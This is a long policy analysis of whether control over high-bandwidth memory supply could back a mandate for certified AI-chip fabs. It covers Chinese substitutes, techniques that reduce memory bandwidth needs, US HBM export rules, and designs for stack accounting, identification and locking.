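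CXMT is reportedly working on custom stacked DRAM of this kind. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) cites a ZDNet Korea report that Chinese firms have made several sample chips and have projects under way with customers. It is still uncertain whether the memory can match HBM in running AI models, how much it will cost, and what yield it will reach in volume production. Samsung and SK hynix are researching similar designs but are in no hurry to sell them, because ordinary DRAM and HBM are very profitable.

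Bonded DRAM could eventually replace HBM for every task, which makes it the most serious long-term threat to the first premise, but it is probably years from doing so at scale. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese firm YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, but flash runs cool and tolerates defects. Huawei plans to practise a related technique, stacking logic on logic, on several generations of phone chips before using it in an Ascend chip in 2030.

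Governments that wanted to slow this route would have to restrict bonding machines, because the DRAM and the logic could both come from Chinese plants. The main suppliers include Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. According to Epoch AI, export controls do not cover their bonding tools, and Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% earlier that year. A ban would not affect machines already sold. It would also hurt industries outside AI, since makers of phone camera sensors and some flash memory use hybrid bonding too.

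### Dividing the work between chips

A company with some HBM can save it for the work that needs it most. The usual method is to run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. The first group reads the prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to the second group, which writes the answer. For DeepSeek-V3, the cache for a 20,000-token prompt is 1.4 GB. A 400-gigabit link could send that in about 0.03 seconds, while a 1-PFLOPS chip would take about 1.5 seconds to run the prefill. The 950PR and 950DT appear to be designed as a pair for this arrangement.

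The split saves more HBM when a model reads a lot and writes little. Suppose the decode chips are 950DTs that each serve 125 users, under the simplifications of the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example. A coding agent that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 would need 1.5 seconds of chip time for prefill and 0.2 seconds for decode. Chips without HBM could handle the prefill, which is about seven-eighths of the total. A model that reads a question of 1,000 tokens and then reasons for 20,000 would need 0.07 seconds for prefill and 5.3 for decode, so the split would save almost no HBM. Real agents fall between the two, because they keep the cache from earlier turns and don't have to reread the same files.

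The split therefore helps least with long reasoning, including the reinforcement learning used to train models for it. For that work, a maker without HBM can try to pool the bandwidth of many slow chips. Mixture-of-experts models suit this well because an operator can give each chip a few experts and route requests from thousands of users to it, a method called wide expert parallelism. Six 950PRs sharing DeepSeek-V3 would each read up to 112 GB at every step, which takes 70 milliseconds. With 256 chips, each chip's share of the experts is about 2.6 GB, which takes under 2 milliseconds to read.

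The KV caches don't shrink in the same way, and the chips have to exchange data at every layer of the model. Huawei responds by linking far more chips than Nvidia does. Its 950 generation allows up to 8,192 chips in one system, called a SuperPoD, while Nvidia's current racks have 72. Huawei reports that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long. Epoch AI concludes that sending many small messages quickly therefore matters more than the bandwidth of each link, which suits Huawei's design.

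The full system may well perform worse than its totals suggest. In Nvidia's racks any chip can reach any other at full speed, but in a system of 8,192 Huawei chips, distant chips share connections that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system. Huawei's software is also immature. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and they could not complete a training run.

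Controls on memory would not prevent either kind of division, because both depend on software and network equipment. American and Chinese companies have published many of the methods. However, the operator has to buy, power and connect more chips for the same result.

### Models that read less memory

Developers can also change the model so that the chip reads fewer bytes for each token, most simply by storing each parameter less precisely. In TrendForce's example, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB in the usual 16-bit format and 35 GB in the 4-bit format that the Ascend 950 supports. For a single user, a chip with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth could then generate up to 46 tokens a second instead of 11. The model loses some accuracy, but developers can reduce the loss by accounting for the lower precision during training.

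Long conversations need a different solution, because their caches can be larger than the parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, has a small extra component that picks out the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to the next one, and the model reads the cache only for those. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 7 GB. The selected part is 0.14 GB, plus a short index entry for every token. This weakens one of the strongest arguments for HBM, that reading caches for many users with long conversations always takes a lot of bandwidth. The chip still has to store the whole cache, but it can use cheaper memory for that.

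A third technique produces more than one token each time the chip reads the parameters. The model, or a smaller one, guesses the next few tokens, and the full model then checks all the guesses together, much as it would read a prompt. DeepSeek reports that V3 writes 1.8 times as fast when it guesses one token ahead. That would raise the 950PR's limit for a single user from 43 tokens a second to about 77. The gain is smaller with large batches, because the arithmetic units have less idle time to check guesses.

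### Who benefits from the savings

Epoch AI points out that advances like these would help Nvidia as well as Huawei. A technique that saves bandwidth generally doesn't change the ranking of chips. In the 4-bit example, a chip with 4 TB/s goes from 29 tokens a second to 114, but the slower chip speeds up by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 2.5 to 1. Guessing ahead is a partial exception, because the chip with slower memory has more idle arithmetic capacity for checking the guesses.

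This argument works well for competition between Huawei and Nvidia but less well for the backstop. If a foundry mandate is meant to stop anyone from training or running systems above a fixed level of capability, the speed of certified chips doesn't matter. A chip that generates 46 tokens a second is useful to its owner even if somebody else has one that generates 114. The savings would be harmless only if the dangerous level of capability rose with them, for example if the concern were one country's lead over another.

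Huawei's own plans are better evidence that HBM still matters, because the company would not go to such trouble over fast memory if phone memory worked equally well. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that it means to move its main chips to slower memory. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to have 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, nine times that of the 950PR. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a memory design in February 2027 with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

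Even so, Huawei seems to be keeping a version for prefill. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Huawei scheduled a 960DT for early 2027 and a 960PR for the third quarter at its September 2026 conference. It also mentions up to a petabyte of HBM in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 250 GB per chip. This doesn't establish what memory the 960PR will use, because Huawei also uses the name HBM for the memory in the 950PR.

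Memory shortages can change chip roadmaps, and may already be changing Nvidia's. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for its Rubin Ultra chip, originally planned with 1 TB. Epoch AI still expects the chip to have at least 22 TB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia would be giving up capacity to preserve bandwidth, whereas Huawei kept the 910C's capacity in the 950PR but halved the bandwidth.

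## The December 2024 export controls on high-bandwidth memory

The United States already withholds HBM from Chinese makers of AI accelerators under *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau restricted the memory to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

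The bureau released the rule on 2 December 2024, and it took effect that day. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 5 December. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, which gave Chinese buyers about four weeks to place final orders.

### Which memory counts

The rule added an entry called 3A090.c to the US list of controlled goods, next to the entries for AI processors, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The new entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density "greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter", where:

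memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) / area of the package or stack (mm²)

If a stack has its own package, the seller uses the package's bandwidth and area. The rule applies whether or not the memory follows the industry standard for HBM, so a manufacturer can't avoid it with a slightly different design.

The table gives the density of five kinds of memory, assuming that each part covers 100 square millimetres, about the size of a fingernail. Real parts vary in size, so the last column gives the area below which each part's density would exceed 2 and the rule would cover it.

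| Part | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² | Area for a density of 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 2.6 | 128 |
| HBM2E stack | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 4.6 | 230 |
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 8.2 | 410 |
| GDDR7 chip | 32 | 25 | 100 | 1.0 | 50 |
| LPDDR5X package | 64 | 10.7 | 86 | 0.9 | 43 |

HBM3 exceeds the threshold by so much that its exact area hardly matters. Only HBM2 is close to the threshold, and the bureau stated in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. GDDR7 and LPDDR5X fall below it unless their packages are less than about half the assumed size. The bureau intended this exclusion because it did not want to control ordinary consumer memory.

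The controls limit memory bandwidth density rather than bandwidth alone because a chip designer could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. Under a density limit, a designer who uses uncontrolled memory needs more area to reach the same bandwidth. Matching the H100's 3.35 TB/s would take at least 1,675 square millimetres of uncontrolled memory, about twice the area of the largest possible logic die. Matching the B300's 8 TB/s would take at least 4,000 square millimetres.

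It is less clear whether the memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR meets the threshold. If the chip has eight modules that carry 200 GB/s each, as its published figures suggest, they would count as HBM only if each covered less than 100 square millimetres. A backstop that used the US definition might therefore miss this memory. The definition works better for DRAM made to be bonded directly onto a processor. A 400-square-millimetre die that carried 5 TB/s would have a density of 12.5 GB/s per square millimetre, so the rule would cover it if a company sold it separately.

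### Which sales need a licence

A seller needs a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in the bureau's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Sales elsewhere also need a licence if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of those places. Selling to a Huawei subsidiary in Malaysia therefore requires a licence, as selling to Huawei in Shenzhen does. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that the bureau confirmed a similar principle for AI chips in May 2026.

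The bureau presumes denial when a Chinese company applies for a licence, but presumes approval for a foreign company's own operations in China. A plant there owned by a South Korean or American firm can therefore probably still get HBM.

These requirements covered fewer countries than those for AI processors, which at the time also needed licences for two further country groups. A memory maker could send HBM to a local company in many of the countries in those groups without a licence.

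### How US law reaches South Korean memory

A sale of HBM from South Korea to China need not involve anyone in the United States. The bureau claims authority over such sales through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The bureau wrote the rule's current HBM version for AI chips in October 2022.

A foreign-made product can fall under this rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It can also fall under the rule if the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is itself the product of such technology. A memory maker could design a stack entirely in South Korea and still need a US licence because one of the machines on the production line depends on American technology.

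The second test covers nearly every chipmaker. In a related provision on chipmaking tools, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any integrated circuit, wherever it is made, has passed through at least one qualifying American tool, because such tools are so common in chip plants.

The controls bear on the third premise, that governments can make the three memory firms supply only certified accelerators. The United States restricted SK hynix and Samsung without waiting for a South Korean law, so one government may be enough to impose a condition on all three firms, at least while they depend on American tools. The United States would have much less power over CXMT. The licence requirement covers transfers within China, so in principle it could apply to CXMT's own HBM if the company makes it with American equipment, but a Chinese supplier is very unlikely to apply for a US licence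 to sell to a Chinese customer.

### A restriction on buyers, not on fabs

The US rule depends on the buyer and the destination, not on which fab made the logic die, so it would sometimes allow a sale that a backstop for a foundry mandate would block, or the reverse.

Suppose a fab in Malaysia turned inspectors away, and a Malaysian company ordered HBM to use with the fab's processors. The December 2024 rule would not require a licence, since neither the country nor the buyer is on the bureau's list, but under a backstop the memory makers would have to refuse the order. If a Chinese fab admitted inspectors and built every required feature into its chips, its customers could buy HBM under the backstop, but licence applications would still face a presumption of denial under the US rule.

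Huawei is still a useful stand-in for a customer short of HBM. But its experience is weaker evidence that memory makers could tell certified customers from uncertified ones, because the US rule has never required them to make that distinction.

### License Exception HBM

One part of the rule makes a sale depend on what the buyer puts the memory into. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some companies send HBM to China for packaging without applying for a licence each time. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a close ally, such as South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent company.

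The exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. HBM2 at its basic speed meets this limit if the stack covers more than 78 square millimetres. An HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 139 square millimetres, and an HBM3 stack more than 248. In practice, the exception is probably limited to HBM2, which is too old to be much use in a new accelerator.

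The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. The bureau does not allow distributors because it worries that they could divert the memory. The packaging also cannot take place at a plant in China that makes advanced chips, so a company could not use the exception to deliver memory to SMIC's advanced fabs.

The requirements after packaging depend on who owns the packaging site. A site with an American or allied owner must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. A Chinese-owned site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM units inside them and compares the total with the number it sent. In both cases, the finished chips must generally stay below the performance thresholds for AI processors.

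An exporter whose count is off by more than 1% must stop shipping to the designer and the packaging site until it finds out why. If it can't find the cause, it must report the discrepancy to the bureau within 60 days of discovering it, with the quantities, the names of the parties and the steps it has taken. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year.

This rule is the closest US law comes to the stack-by-stack accounting a backstop would need, but its 1% tolerance is generous at scale. An exporter that shipped a million stacks could lose 10,000 without triggering the rule, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. Ordinary packaging failures could also cause false alarms. At the 80% yield Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 910C, a fifth of the stacks would end up in packages that don't work. Unless the packaging site returned those too, the exporter couldn't tell scrap from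 theft.

### Memory inside a finished chip

The rule restricts HBM as a separate product. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, the memory entry no longer applies if "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", and the seller instead classifies the whole package by its arithmetic performance. A stack's own base die does not count as a processor here, because the entry explicitly includes HBM attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface.

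The main measure of arithmetic performance is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the stricter entry, 3A090.a, applies at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more if the performance density (TPP divided by the area of the logic dies) is at least 5.92. The milder entry, 3A090.b, covers many of the chips just below these thresholds. Memory bandwidth does not appear in either entry.

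Nvidia's H20 fell outside the AI-chip entries even though it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than an H100. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b can begin. Its die covers a little over 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which 3A090.b would cover a chip with that TPP. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but through a separate notice to Nvidia.

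The bureau considered this treatment safe because it thought the controls on finished chips were strict enough to deal with any HBM inside them. That is reasonable if the memory stays in the chip, but smugglers have reportedly paired good memory with a cheap processor, sold the package as a harmless chip and removed the stacks later. The "dominant function" test might catch an obvious fake, but it sets no minimum for how much processing a package must do.

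The controls on finished chips can also change separately from those on memory. In a rule published in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions on US supply and the recipient's security. The H200 contains HBM3E, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of being allowed to buy advanced HBM inside an American accelerator than to buy the same memory for a Chinese one.

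Excluding finished packages from the HBM controls makes sense for a backstop as long as inspectors can identify the processor. A package with a certified logic die should be allowed to ship with its memory, but a weak processor should not be enough to exempt a package with an uncertified die, since the HBM may be the valuable part.

### HBM as a sign of an AI chip

US rules also use HBM as evidence about the processor next to it. Foundries often can't tell what a customer's design is for, and the customer may lie about it. In October 2023 the bureau told foundries to treat the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, because a product with both was very likely to need a licence. But the bureau later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance thresholds, and that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another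 company turn it into something more powerful.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. Before a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI processor under 3A090.a. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

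A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. A designer not on the list can count as "authorized" if it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to the bureau.

For other designers, the foundry has to rely on the contents of the finished package. Either the foundry, working outside China, or one of 24 approved packaging companies must attest to the number of transistors. A package passes if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

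The companies estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. A designer therefore can't get under the 30-billion limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones. With a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, the limit is equivalent to 300 square millimetres of silicon.

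Under the January 2025 rule as it stands, until 2027 HBM does not affect whether a package passes, because the limit is 30 billion transistors with or without it. From 2027, a package with 33 billion transistors would pass only if it had no HBM.

The bureau has foundries and packagers look at the memory to judge whether a logic die is for AI. A backstop to a foundry mandate could reverse this test by having memory makers look at the logic die to decide whether to sell the memory. Both tests depend heavily on the packaging company, which is the first to have the two parts in the same place. The bureau's list of approved packagers could be a starting point for a backstop, although the bureau vetted them for honesty about performance, not for the ability to recognise a certified die.

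### The law in December 2026

The 2 GB/s threshold, the licence requirement for China and License Exception HBM remain in place. The main recent change to the chip controls is a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

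Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a new licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. It excludes 3A090.c, so it does not cover HBM sold separately.

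The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. But it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which is the legal basis for controlling HBM made in South Korea.

It also kept the presumption that foundries must apply, and made it harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries and packagers now have fewer options when a designer is neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The change affects who may use the transistor-count routes, and the firm's summary includes no change to HBM's role in them.

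Two deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, and the first is for designers. The January 2025 rule required allied designers to apply for approved status by April 2026 to keep their authorized status, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to the end of the year. After that, a designer that applies can remain authorized for only 180 days while awaiting a decision.

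The second deadline, which concerns HBM directly, is the end of 2026, when a temporary general licence in the December 2024 rule is set to expire. The licence lets some American and allied companies keep using Chinese factories in their supply chains. They can send HBM to those factories if it will go into AI chips for approved destinations abroad, or into products that the bureau does not regard as advanced computing goods. The bureau made the licence temporary to give companies time to adjust. Without an extension, they will have to use License Exception HBM, which has a much lower limit on memory speed, or apply for individual licences.

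## Selling memory only to makers of certified accelerators

Under the American rule, whether a buyer can get HBM depends largely on its location and ownership. A backstop to a foundry mandate would instead need a rule about the processor, such as one that lets memory makers deliver stacks only for accelerators whose logic dies come from certified fabs. No government has such a rule, and no published proposal appears to set one out in detail. But many of the elements it would need already exist in export law, in plans for AI agreements and in the memory itself.

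### How a supply condition would work

A standard HBM stack can sit beside many different processors, so a memory maker can't ensure on its own that its stacks go only into certified accelerators. It would depend on the packaging plants that join stacks to processors. An inspectorate would keep one list of certified fabs and the logic dies they make, and another of packagers that admit inspectors. Memory makers would ship only to the listed packagers.

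That list could be short. TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists ASE, Amkor, Samsung and China's JCET among the other major providers of assembly and testing.

Before any memory shipped, the accelerator's designer would declare an order, listing the logic die, the fab, the packager, the number of accelerators and the number of stacks in each. The inspectorate would compare the order with the fab's output. For example, if each accelerator used two dies and eight stacks, and the fab had made 200,000 dies, that would be enough for 100,000 accelerators. The designer could then justify at most 800,000 stacks and would have to explain a larger order.

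Companies usually keep such numbers secret. Nvidia's 2026 filing names its foundries (TSMC and Samsung), its three memory suppliers and several assembly contractors, but a declared order would add sites, dates and quantities. Samsung would be an awkward recipient of this information because it sells memory but also competes for foundry and packaging work. The inspectorate could therefore keep the details to itself and tell the memory maker only how many stacks to send and where.

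The memory maker would record the serial number of every stack it shipped. The packager would confirm that the stacks had arrived, record which accelerator each one went into, and set aside any that failed. At the end of each month, the inspectorate would calculate:

unaccounted stacks = opening stock + deliveries − stacks in finished accelerators − scrap − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, but they often have to measure powders and liquids, so some error is unavoidable. Memory stacks can be counted individually, so an honest packager with good records should get a result very close to zero. A gap that persists means bad records, loss or theft.

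When there was a gap, inspectors would visit the plant, count the stock, examine the scrap and check some of the finished accelerators. The inspectorate could stop deliveries until it had an explanation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a similar penalty. A company whose inventory did not match its declarations could lose access to controlled components, much as violators can under chemical weapons controls. The paper also proposes tracking parts with barcodes or radio tags and auditing suppliers, and it cites US rules on tracing tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold as a precedent. But its register covers the machines that make HBM, not the memory itself.

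The count would have to begin inside the memory plant, because a dishonest maker could call good stacks defective and sell them quietly. Inspectors would need to know how many DRAM dies entered the stacking line and how many working stacks came out. Memory makers guard those numbers closely, since they reveal the yield. Samsung would be the hardest company to inspect. It could make both the logic die and the memory and package them together, so no outside company would have records to compare with Samsung's.

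### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, memory makers deliver 10 million stacks to approved packagers. The packagers declare that they put 9.6 million of them into 1.2 million accelerators with eight stacks each. They declare the other 400,000 as scrap and have none left in stock.

If the inspectorate checks only the totals and accepts an error of 1%, the tolerance in License Exception HBM, 100,000 stacks could go missing undetected. A customer of an uncertified fab could use them to build 25,000 accelerators with four stacks each, or 20,000 if only 80% of the packages worked.

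Serial numbers would let inspectors do better, because they could pick items from the packager's records at random and ask to see them. If a share *f* of the recorded items is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, then:

chance of finding nothing wrong = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to two ways the packager could hide the stolen stacks. It could declare more scrap than it has, or declare 12,500 accelerators that don't exist.

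| | Declared figures | Truth if scrap is overstated | Truth if accelerators are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks in accelerators | 9.6 million | 9.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Stacks scrapped | 400,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Stacks diverted | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False share of the records | none | 25% of scrap | 1.04% of accelerators |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of detection | – | 11 | 287 |

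An inspectorate could easily do a few hundred checks. Anyone who reported nonexistent accelerators would also have to invent the certified logic dies inside them, so the fab's records would have to be false too. Stealing 100,000 stacks is therefore much riskier than the 1% tolerance suggests.

The formula assumes that inspectors can see any item they choose and recognise a fake, which is doubtful for scrap. Inspectors may be unable to read a dead stack's serial number, and a packager could fill the scrap bin with cheap defective memory. The packager might also declare working stacks as failures and replace them with real failures from elsewhere. To limit such substitution, packagers could be required to keep all scrap intact until inspectors had examined it, and memory makers could print a mark on every stack.

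Low yields make the problem worse. At an 80% packaging yield, 2 million of the 10 million stacks would be in failed packages, and many of those stacks might still work. Small thefts are also harder to detect than large ones. If only 1,000 of the 400,000 scrapped stacks were missing, inspectors would need about 1,200 random checks to have a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

The stacks that a packager holds legally may be a greater risk than errors in the count. One month's deliveries in the example come to about 830,000 stacks, enough for some 208,000 accelerators with four stacks each. A government that expelled the inspectors could seize all of these stacks. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by allowing only a few days' stock, or by approving packagers only in countries that seem unlikely to leave the agreement. Trade is already moving towards one such place, Taiwan. *South Korean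 chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, July 2026) reported that a growing share of South Korea's chip exports was going there, where TSMC leads the packaging of the HBM. But China would probably object to sending its logic dies to Taiwan for packaging.

### How inspectors could identify a stack

Each HBM stack already has a machine-readable serial number. JESD235A, an HBM2-era standard from the industry's standards body, JEDEC, specifies a read-only 82-bit record in each stack that gives the manufacturer, the place, year and week of manufacture, the capacity and the serial number. The standard assigns manufacturer codes only to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron and reserves the rest. The serial number has 34 bits, which allows about 17 billion values, far more than the industry needs.

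A processor reads this record through a slow test port called IEEE 1500. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, reports that HBM has kept the port through HBM3, so a processor can probably still read the identity of newer stacks.

Reading the record through the processor is safe only if the inspectors trust the processor. A certified accelerator could read the serial numbers of its stacks and sign the list with its secret key, which would let inspectors check it remotely, but an uncertified processor could report any numbers its maker chose. The JEDEC standard requires test pins that run straight to the outside of the package and lets the memory maker decide their function. The memory maker could perhaps use them to let inspectors read a stack directly.

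A serial number can't prove that a stack is genuine, because anyone who reads the number can copy it. Proof would require a secret inside the stack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a suitable technique, the physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, usually in SRAM cells. If the base die had such a circuit, an inspector could send it a random number and verify its signed reply, which a counterfeiter who knew only the serial number could not produce.

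Base dies are gaining room for circuits like this. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung wants to make the base die, now mostly a passive connection, far more capable. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes base dies customised for particular accelerators, starting with HBM4, and names OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD among the companies planning custom HBM.

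Customisation might also unintentionally make diversion harder. A stack with a standard interface can work with any processor that follows the standard, whereas a stack with a base die made for one Nvidia chip might be useless to Huawei. The benefit would depend on how much the custom interfaces differ from the standard one.

### Memory that works only with certified processors

If a stack could detect whether a processor was certified and work only with those that were, a stolen stack would be worthless and the inspectorate would hardly need to count stacks. No published design appears to do this for HBM and AI processors, but engineers have described several of the necessary parts.

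InvisiMem, a design that *SecDDR* (2022) discusses, comes close to locking memory to particular processors. It is designed for the Hybrid Memory Cube, a type of stacked memory that exchanges data in packets. The processor and the memory's logic layer authenticate each other, then attach a short cryptographic code to each packet that lets the receiver detect tampering. This is meant to protect data on the wires between them, but if the memory accepts only packets with a valid code, a processor without the right key can't use it.

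HBM does not use packets, and its interface is more like DDR's than the Hybrid Memory Cube's. *SecDDR* rejects InvisiMem for ordinary DDR memory because InvisiMem would require fundamental changes to the memory system. Checking every transfer would also add heavy overhead to memory that moves terabytes a second.

A simpler design would check the processor only when the accelerator starts. The base die would send a random number, the processor would sign it with a key that the inspectorate had approved, and the base die would open the data connections if the signature was valid. This would barely slow the accelerator. However, if one approved key leaked, it might unlock every stack, because a stack sealed in a package has no independent way to receive notice that the inspectorate has cancelled the key.

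Pairing each stack permanently with one processor would reduce this danger. The packager would need the inspectorate's authorisation for each pairing, and the base die would then store the processor's identity in tiny fuses that nobody can reset. A thief who removed the stack from a certified accelerator could not use it with another processor.

Memory makers have experience with similar locks. The Micron patent *Semiconductor device with secure access key and associated methods and systems* (Meier and Van Leeuwen, 2021) describes memory that stores a key in its fuses. The key controls changes to the fuses and access to other secure features, but not ordinary reading and writing. Patents also cover memory that locks itself if it goes too long without receiving a valid key.

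A determined government might still break the lock. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept a bad signature by disturbing its voltage at the moment of the check. Packagers also have to test stacks before pairing them, so the memory needs a test mode, and an attacker would try to use that mode to bypass the lock.

The lock would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A change to HBM could well take as long, and stacks made before it would remain unlocked.

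Petrie and Aarne also consider using the memory itself to enforce an AI agreement. HBM now has little or no programmable computing ability, but Samsung and SK hynix are trying to add processors that can do some calculations inside the stack. Those processors could also run the enforcement software. They could take snapshots of the memory's contents, or repeat a random fraction of the accelerator's calculations to check that it was doing what its owner claimed. One reason Petrie and Aarne give for choosing HBM is that it is hard to make and all leading accelerators use it.

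This idea may suit a backstop better than a lock does, because the memory would bring some of the mandate's features even into an accelerator whose logic die came from an uncertified fab. But Petrie and Aarne only list it in a table of components that might be repurposed, and they concentrate on other designs. They do not explain how a stack's report would reach inspectors if the processor beside it did not relay it.

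### Memory makers in proposals for AI agreements

Writers on AI agreements often mention the small number of memory makers, usually as a reason to think that governments could monitor chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, argue that a regime could keep new chips under control because few companies supply HBM, advanced packaging and advanced logic, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip and that, if tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether by closing the few plants involved.

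Koopmanschap and Barten do not develop memory supply into a separate control. Their survey of eight proposals sorts the policies for keeping new chips under control into 11 categories, such as fab inspections, production caps and export controls on AI chips. None of the categories is specifically a condition on memory sales, although some may be broad enough to include one. They also expect secret fabs to become feasible as violations require less computing power, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment in response. A supply condition on memory would address the same weakness.

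Scher and Thiergart come closer to a rule about components. Their list of measures includes a shared system of export controls on AI chips and "major components", under which exports would in effect need a licence from an international authority. HBM would be an obvious candidate, but the entry does not specify any components or what a buyer would have to prove. Other entries cover parts of the accounting: a register of important production plants, records of each transfer and storage of components, and inventory audits during fab inspections.

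Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to make shared export controls withstand a country's later decision to break the agreement. This problem applies strongly to memory because a supply condition controls only new deliveries. A country could comply for several years, build up a stock of accelerators and memory, and then leave.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further by tracking AI chips from the memory plants onwards, which could provide the records needed to limit memory sales to makers of certified accelerators. The remaining step would be to make each delivery of memory depend on the certification of a particular logic die.

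### What the memory makers and South Korea would gain or lose

A supply condition works only if all three memory makers follow it, because any one of them could supply a large uncertified fleet by itself. *Artificial Intelligence* gives the largest about 57% of the market and reports a concentration index of 4,174, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly would score 10,000. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% produce exactly the published figure. If the smallest company supplied 21% of the stacks in the invented example, it would make 2.1 million a year, enough for 525,000 accelerators with four stacks each.

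The small number of companies makes an agreement easier to negotiate and police. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. However, governments would have to impose the condition, because competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer risk prosecution under competition law.

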